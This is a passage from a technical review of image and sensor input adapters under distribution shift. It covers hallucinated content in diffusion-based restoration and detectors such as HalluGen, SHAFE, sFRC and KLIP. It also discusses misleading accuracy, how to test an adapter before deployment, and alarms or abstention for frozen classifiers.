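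YODA can also skip the repeated denoising and output its first estimate, which approximates the average of all plausible images. This estimate is blurrier but contains less invented content, much like the output of Cohen and colleagues' L1 model. The table shows how well a lesion detector trained elsewhere outlined white-matter lesions in 52 people.

| Scan given to the detector | Overlap with manual outlines (Dice) |
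|---|---|
| Real Flair scan | 59.4% |
| YODA, first estimate | 58.7% |
| YODA, average of ten outputs | 58.5% |
| YODA, one full diffusion output | 56.1% |
| SynDiff | 55.7% |

The blurrier images worked better than the realistic ones and almost as well as real scans. This is encouraging for input adapters, since nobody retrained the detector for the translated images. But the input must contain the relevant information, as the T1 and T2 scans given to YODA evidently did. In pelvic images, averaging and the first estimate left the inner organs blurred, because the MRI scan did not determine how they should look on CT.

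Diffusion models can produce false structure even without a shift. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) describes samples, such as hands with more than five fingers, that match the statistics of the training data but break its rules.

### Confidence after adaptation

The frozen classifier receives only the adapted input, so if adapted inputs have exactly the source distribution, its average confidence is the same as on source data. This is why confidence could not reveal the reversed sensor, and it cannot reveal a wrong class mix either. In the case of the exact match to a balanced source, a classifier that is well calibrated on source data keeps an average confidence of 97.7%, although only 60.0% of its predictions are right.

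Lost information can have the same effect. The sensor with no offset adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, which limits any classifier to 81.4% accuracy. Suppose an ideal generative adapter replaces each noisy reading with a random clean reading, chosen in proportion to its probability given the noisy one.

| Input to the frozen classifier | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading | 81.4% | 95.9% |
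| Restored reading | 74.3% | 97.7% |

The classifier was already overconfident on noisy readings because it was trained on clean ones. Restoring the readings makes it more confident and less accurate. For example, given a noisy reading of 0.1, the probability of the high class is 54%, but the frozen classifier reports 69%. The adapter turns this reading into a clean one, typically near −0.8 or +0.8, and the classifier then reports 99.8% confidence in one class or the other. The class is still uncertain, because the adapter chose between −0.8 and +0.8 at random, but the classifier receives only the chosen value.

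Retraining the classifier can correct some of this. If an owner degrades labelled source inputs in the same way as the test inputs, restores them with the adapter and trains the classifier on the results, the classifier can learn how often a clear-looking input is wrong. A frozen classifier isn't trained on restored inputs, so it can't learn this. Some adapters, such as GDA, ITEM and SF-FPA, add to the problem by choosing corrections partly for the confidence they produce.

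DDA, by Gao and colleagues, averages the classifier's predictions on the original and adapted images. This offers limited protection, because the classifier can be highly confident about an image with false content. If it gives a tumour a probability of 60% on the original scan and 5% on an adapted scan from which the tumour has vanished, the average is 32.5%, and the system reports no tumour.

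## Detecting and limiting false content

An owner who knows how the shift altered the data can detect false content that contradicts the original input. If the false content is consistent with that input, the owner needs a trusted image of the same scene or outside knowledge to detect it.

### Checking an adapted input against the original

Suppose the old scanner would have produced an image s, and the new scanner produces x = d(s) + noise, where d is a known degradation such as a blur. The owner can apply d to the adapted image a(x) and compare the result with x. If the difference is larger than the noise could cause, the adapted image contains an error.

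For the sensor that reads 1.5 too high, d adds 1.5. Given a new reading of 0.6, the correct adapter outputs −0.9, which d maps back to 0.6, matching the reading. The mirror map outputs 0.9, which d maps to 2.4, so it fails the check.

*HalluGen* (Kim et al.) calls an error that fails this check an intrinsic hallucination and one that passes it an extrinsic hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations are possible whenever the degradation loses information. Suppose a scanner records only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels. A recorded value of 5 could come from two grey pixels of 5, or from a black pixel of 0 beside a bright one of 10. An adapter can therefore add a bright spot to a plain grey area and still pass the check if it darkens the neighbouring pixel by the same amount.

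*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves limits on such errors. If the noise never exceeds ε, the degraded version of the true image is within ε of the measurement x. The degraded version of any adapted image that passes the check is also within ε of x, so the two degraded versions are within 2ε of each other. False detail that passes must therefore be almost invisible in the measurement, although it can be large in the adapted image.

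They also prove that some errors are unavoidable. In the pixel example, the pairs (0, 10) and (10, 0) both fit the recorded value, so any single answer must differ from one of them by at least half the distance between them. The general result covers every method whose answers fit the measurement and hardly vary between runs. For some true images, such a method's errors will be about half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit the measurement. A more informative measurement can reduce this limit, but a better network cannot remove it.

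To estimate that distance, Iagaru and colleagues search a collection of realistic images for those whose degraded versions fit x, then measure how far apart the matches are. An owner could use the same search to check whether the matches belong to different classes. A finite collection may not contain the most different matches, so the search tends to underestimate the ambiguity.

### When the degradation is unknown

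Owners often use an adapter because they do not know exactly what changed, so they have to guess d. If the engineer wrongly believes that the new sensor reports 1.5 − s, applying this d to the mirror map's output of 0.9 gives 0.6, which passes the check. An offset wrongly estimated as 2.3 also passes for every reading, just as it gave zero cycle loss, because the adapter and the check both use the wrong offset.

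Restoration can also distort an image when the degradation is only partly known. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, study methods that use a diffusion model to restore an image while keeping it consistent with the measurement. If such a method assumes slightly the wrong blur, it distorts the image to compensate for the error. They calculate which mismatches with the measurement could be explained by plausible variation in the blur, and penalise those less. This reduced the average squared error by 51% to 92% on motion blur, compared with methods that assumed one average blur, and by 9% to 20% in their main test on Gaussian blur.

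The same allowance would make a consistency check fairer but weaker, because an owner who accepts any mismatch that an uncertain blur could explain must also accept false content that produces the same mismatch. The allowance also requires calibration data on how the blur varies. *Resolving Blind Inverse Problems under Dynamic Range Compression* (2026) warns that if even the general form of the degradation is unknown, a poor estimate can override the generative model's knowledge and create hallucinated artefacts.

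### HalluGen

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need images in which they know what is false. Human labels are a poor substitute. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' Cohen's kappa was only 0.30.

HalluGen, which they released in December 2025, avoids this problem by creating the errors deliberately. It starts from high-quality MRI scans of healthy brains and simulates a weaker scanner by changing the contrast, reducing the resolution fourfold and adding blur. A diffusion model then restores each scan, and a correction at every step keeps the result consistent with the degraded scan.

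To create an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen reverses that correction inside a few small patches, which pushes their content away from the measurement. For an extrinsic one, it keeps the correction but pushes the patches away from the true image, both in their pixels and in the features a pretrained network extracts from them. For each of 1,450 brain slices, the dataset has an ordinary restoration, an intrinsic version and an extrinsic version, for a total of 4,350 images.

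The altered patches contain the wrong anatomy. Kim and colleagues used a program to outline grey matter, white matter and fluid in the restored and true images, then divided the area the outlines shared by the total area they covered. This overlap was 0.86 for ordinary restorations and about 0.36 inside the altered patches. Yet the altered images remained realistic. Their FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real ones, was 0.36 to 0.43, compared with 0.32 for ordinary restorations. Two experts who tried to tell altered images from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, close to chance.

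The next table gives the mean squared error inside the patches.

| Restored image | Error against the measurement | Error against the true image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary restoration | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The extrinsic hallucinations had almost twice the error of the ordinary restorations when compared with the true image, but they fit the measurement better, so an owner who used consistency to choose between the two would pick the false image.

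### Detectors with and without the true image

Common measures of image quality also miss these errors, even when they compare the restored image with the true one. LPIPS, which compares the features of two images, had an AUC of 0.51 for separating intrinsic hallucinations from ordinary restorations and 0.50 for extrinsic ones. MS-SSIM, which compares structure at several scales, had an AUC of 0.79 for intrinsic hallucinations but 0.21 for extrinsic ones, so it usually rated extrinsic hallucinations as better than ordinary restorations.

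One reason is that these measures average over the whole image, while a hallucination may fill only one patch. Kim and colleagues designed SHAFE to give more weight to the worst patches. It blurs both images slightly, computes the difference δ_i between their features in each patch i, and combines the differences as

SHAFE = Σ_i w_i · δ_i, with w_i = exp(δ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(δ_j/τ).

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the largest differences. Suppose 99 patches differ by 0.02 and one differs by 0.30. The plain average is 0.023, but SHAFE with τ = 0.01 is 0.30.

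| Detector | Needs the true image | AUC, intrinsic | AUC, extrinsic | AUC, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Yes | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet50 features | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 features | Yes | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Trained detector | No | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The last column covers 300 hand-labelled outputs from three ordinary restoration programs. SHAFE's performance on these outputs depends heavily on which network supplies the features. With ResNet50, SHAFE scored 0.58, the same as a simple pixel comparison.

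The trained detector in the last row is the only one an owner could run on live inputs. It is a small network that takes the degraded and restored images as input and was trained on HalluGen's labelled examples. It reaches an AUC of 0.77 on extrinsic hallucinations, even though these agree with the measurement. The network can learn what healthy brains usually look like, which is outside knowledge, and it may also have learned traces that HalluGen's method leaves behind.

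An AUC of 0.73 on real errors is useful for choosing which images to review first, but too low to certify an image as free of false content. The human labels used to calculate that figure may also be unreliable, because the two experts agreed so little. HalluGen's scans all come from healthy adults, so the results do not show whether a detector would notice a missing tumour or flag a real one as false.

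### Comparing patches with a reference scan

Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration developed sFRC (March 2026) for cases where a trusted scan of the same patient exists. It compares the restored image with that scan in small patches, one range of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad shapes to fine detail and noise.

For each patch, sFRC applies a Fourier transform to both images and groups the results into rings of similar frequency. In each ring q, it computes the correlation

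FRC(q) = Σ F₁ · F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate and the sums run over the ring. The correlation is near 1 where the patches agree and usually falls as the frequency rises. The method records the frequency at which it drops below a chosen level, 0.5 for the CT scans. If that happens at too low a frequency, sFRC flags the patch as a possible hallucination.

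To decide which drop-off frequencies were too low, Kc and colleagues marked plaque-like structures, indentations and distortions in five restored CT images, with advice from a medical officer. They set the cutoff just above the highest drop-off frequency among these known errors, then relaxed it slightly, to about 32% of the highest frequency the image could hold. A higher cutoff catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

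They tested two restoration networks, SRGAN and SR-WGAN, on scans whose resolution they had reduced fourfold. Both networks had been trained on scans processed with a smooth setting, which suppresses fine detail. The test used 188 images of one patient, processed once with that setting and once with a sharp setting absent from the training data. The table gives the share of 12,032 patches that sFRC flagged.

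| Restoration method | Smooth scans | Sharp scans |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |

Both networks produced more flagged patches on the unfamiliar scans. SR-WGAN produced more than SRGAN on both sets, although it scored better on two standard measures of image quality. Some of its extra flags may be false alarms. In one confirmed error, SRGAN made fatty tissue look like air, which could mislead a radiologist because air in the wrong place is a warning sign.

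These may not be purely hallucination rates, because sFRC also flagged more than a third of the patches produced by bicubic interpolation. Interpolation fills in missing pixels with a smooth curve and adds little false detail, so those patches were presumably flagged because they were blurred. A flag therefore means that detail is missing or wrong, and someone has to look at the patch to find out which. Interpolation involves no training, yet its share of flagged patches was also 2.2 points higher on the sharp scans, so part of the networks' increase of about 3 points may come from sharp scans being harder to restore.

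sFRC can also miss errors, particularly when a false structure is spread over several patches, although it flagged some of these in neighbouring slices of the same scan. Because it needs a reference for every image, sFRC can test an adapter before deployment but cannot monitor it afterwards, when only the new scanner's image exists.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

An adapter can remove real lesions and still raise accuracy. Suppose a test set has 950 healthy patients and 50 with a lesion, and the adapter's source images came mostly from healthy patients. The adapter removes the new scanner's speckle, which the classifier often mistook for lesions, but it also removes many small lesions.

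| | Original inputs | Adapted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients classified correctly | 665 of 950 | 903 of 950 |
| Lesions detected | 40 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 70.5% | 91.8% |
| Sensitivity to lesions | 80% | 30% |
| Patients flagged | 325 | 62 |

Accuracy rises by 21.3 percentage points because healthy patients make up 95% of the set. The adapter prevents 238 false alarms but causes 25 more missed lesions, so it is worth using only if a missed lesion is less than about 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and few hospitals would accept that ratio. The average of the two classes' accuracies, which weights them equally, falls from 75.0% to 62.5%.

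Without labels, the owner could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The classifier flags 32.5% of patients on the original inputs and 6.2% (62 patients) on the adapted ones. An owner who knows that about 5% of patients have lesions would find the second figure reassuring, but only 15 of the 62 flagged patients have lesions.

### Testing an adapter before deployment

A simple test is to run the adapter on unshifted source inputs. These need no correction, so any loss of accuracy comes from the adapter. Such a test showed that DDA lost accuracy on ordinary photographs. The test suits adapters meant to leave source-like inputs unchanged. An adapter that always subtracts 1.5 would fail it, because an unshifted reading does not need the correction. For such an adapter, the owner can apply a simulated shift to labelled source inputs, adapt them and compare the results with the originals.

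The class mix also needs to be varied, either in the test batches or in the training data, depending on the adapter's design. If the adapter estimates its correction from a batch, the owner can give it labelled batches with, say, 5%, 30% and 70% lesions and check that sensitivity stays about the same. The order of the inputs should be tested in a similar way for these adapters. If the adapter is a network that handles one image at a time, changing the mix of the test set cannot change what it does to any image, so the training mix has to be varied instead. This is why Cohen and colleagues trained a separate set of translators for each share of tumours.

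Next, the owner should compare the classifier's predictions before and after adaptation, separately for each true class. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts "new errors", which are correct predictions that an intervention made wrong. In the invented example, the classifier found 25 fewer lesions after adaptation, but it may have missed 27 that it used to find and found two that it used to miss. The owner should inspect those 27 for content that the adapter removed.

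The comparison should also cover each kind of shift separately. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests of model adaptation, the corruptions and severities under which adaptation helped, and those under which it harmed, were nearly the same for three methods, so switching methods would not have avoided most of the harm.

Even a perfect result on a rare class leaves some doubt. If an adapter preserves all 50 lesions in a test, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. Conditions absent from the source data need a different test, because the frozen classifier has no label for them and its accuracy doesn't measure whether the adapter preserves them. A reviewer or a separate detector has to check whether the unusual area is still visible after adaptation.

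The most direct evidence comes from paired references, such as the same slide scanned on both machines or the same people scanned on each brain scanner. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) tests its image translator on ten people scanned this way, comparing each translated scan with a real one from the intended scanner. It also checks whether a classifier can still identify the scanner and whether another model can still predict the person's age. The age test is necessary because an adapter could hide the scanner's identity by erasing anatomy. With paired scans, an owner can also use sFRC or SHAFE to find the patches that changed most.

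### Limiting changes and keeping the original

Limits on the adapter can prevent some kinds of false content, but an overall limit on the size of a change does little to protect small features. Suppose a lesion covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 512 by 512 image and is 40 brightness levels darker than its surroundings. Erasing it changes the average pixel by 0.06 levels, while a useful correction that brightens the whole image by 5 levels changes it by 5. A limit on the average change strict enough to protect the lesion would also forbid the correction.

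A limit on each pixel works better here. If no pixel may change by more than 10 levels, the adapter can at most lighten the lesion by 10 and darken its surroundings by 10, which leaves at least half of the contrast. But the adapter then cannot correct a shift larger than 10 levels, and small changes can still alter a prediction, as they do in deliberate attacks on classifiers. Restricting the kind of change, for example to one gain for the whole image, gives stronger protection when the shift is simple enough.

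Adapted images can look convincing on their own, so the owner should also store every original input for reviewers to compare with the adapted version. If someone later discovers a fault in the adapter, the owner can find the affected cases and process them again.

If the original inputs are stored, the system can also skip adaptation when it does harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with model adaptation on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the images arrived one class at a time, an update that worked well in other orders scored 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model. Their controller, PORTAL, scored 51.28%. It uses a few labels from each batch to choose between the available predictions, which always include those of the unchanged model. On another dataset, VLCS, always using an update lowered the score by 11.26 percentage points, while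 using it only when it made fewer errors on the labelled inputs lowered the score by 0.35 points.

The same approach should work with an input adapter, since a frozen classifier can make predictions from both the original and adapted versions of an input. One label then tests both predictions, and only inputs on which they disagree help to decide which version gives more accurate predictions. The labelled inputs must represent the batch, because Zhang and colleagues show that collecting more biased labels can make the wrong choice more certain. The owner must also choose the right goal, since a controller that maximised accuracy would choose the adapter in the lesion example.

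### Alarms and abstention

An alarm for new shifts should monitor the raw inputs, because the adapter can remove signs of a shift from its output. Suppose an adapter subtracts whatever offset makes the average sensor reading match the source average of zero. The raw average is 1.5 when the adapter is tested and later rises to 2.0. The adapted average stays at zero, so an alarm placed after the adapter would not go off. An alarm placed before it would need only about 100 readings to detect the rise, which would be more than four times the standard error. The alarm should compare new readings with those on which the owner tested the adapter. Comparing them with the source would set it off constantly, because they already differ from the source in the way the adapter is meant to correct.

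After an alarm, the owner needs a few labels or an inspection of the sensor to find the cause and choose a response. The raw average could have risen because the offset grew to 2.0 or because the share of high-class objects grew from 50% to 75%. Subtracting 2.0 is correct in the first case, but in the second it lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 88.1%.

Alarms for images must detect small, unfamiliar features. *KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) does this while a diffusion model reconstructs an image from incomplete measurements. At each step, the method corrects the image to fit the measurement. Large corrections mean that the measurement conflicts with what the model learned in training. KLIP adds up the squared corrections in each block of the image. In a test on CT scans, a small added star hardly changed the total for the whole image, but blocks containing the star had clearly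 higher totals than most others. KLIP can also locate synthetic liver tumours with a diffusion model trained only on scans of healthy livers. Since the corrections depend on the assumed degradation, a wrong assumption could also cause large corrections and false alarms.

Other alarms estimate the classifier's error rate from its uncertainty. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents one for models that keep updating themselves. Suppose the classifier is uncertain but correct on 5% of source inputs, and uncertain on 30% of new inputs. If uncertainty still distinguishes right from wrong predictions well enough, at least 25% of the new predictions must be wrong. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, with an allowance for sampling error, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance.

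Schirmer and colleagues prove a limit on the rate of false alarms but not on the rate of missed failures, and an input adapter can cause a missed failure. If the adapter's outputs match the source distribution, the share of uncertain inputs is the same as on the source, and the lower bound cannot exceed the source error. The alarm would not go off in the earlier example, where an exact match to a balanced source left only 60.0% of predictions correct.

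Abstention, in which the system refers a case to a person instead of answering, has the same weakness if it depends on confidence after adaptation. A better rule for a generative adapter is to run it several times on the same input and abstain if the predictions vary. Given the noisy sensor's reading of 0.1, an ideal adapter would produce a high reading in about 54% of runs and a low one in the rest, so repeated runs would show uncertainty that can't be seen in a single run.

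This rule fails when most runs make the same mistake. At the specialist clinic, the adapter would draw a lesion in only 17% of its runs for patients who have an 81% chance of having one. An owner who abstained only when the runs were more evenly split than 17% to 83% would report most of these patients as healthy.

### Averaging and disagreement

DDA averages the classifier's predictions on the original and adapted inputs. Averaging missed the vanished tumour that the classifier rated at 0.60 on the original scan and 0.05 on the adapted one, because the average, 0.325, was below the threshold of 0.5. With 0.05 on the adapted scan, the original would need a probability of at least 0.95 for the average to reach that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch this case but also cause more false alarms.

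Reporting a lesion whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.5 on either the original or the adapted input would protect against missing lesions that the adapter removes. In the invented test set of 1,000 patients, this rule would find at least the 40 lesions that the classifier found on the original inputs. But it would also keep all 285 original false alarms, so the adapter would not help healthy patients.

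The system could instead refer a patient to a radiologist whenever the two predictions disagree. The number of flagged patients falls from 325 to 62, so the predictions disagree for at least 263 patients, at least 25 of whom have a lesion. The radiologist would have to review more than a quarter of all patients to recover the lesions that the adapter removed, and would still not see any lesion that the classifier missed on both versions.
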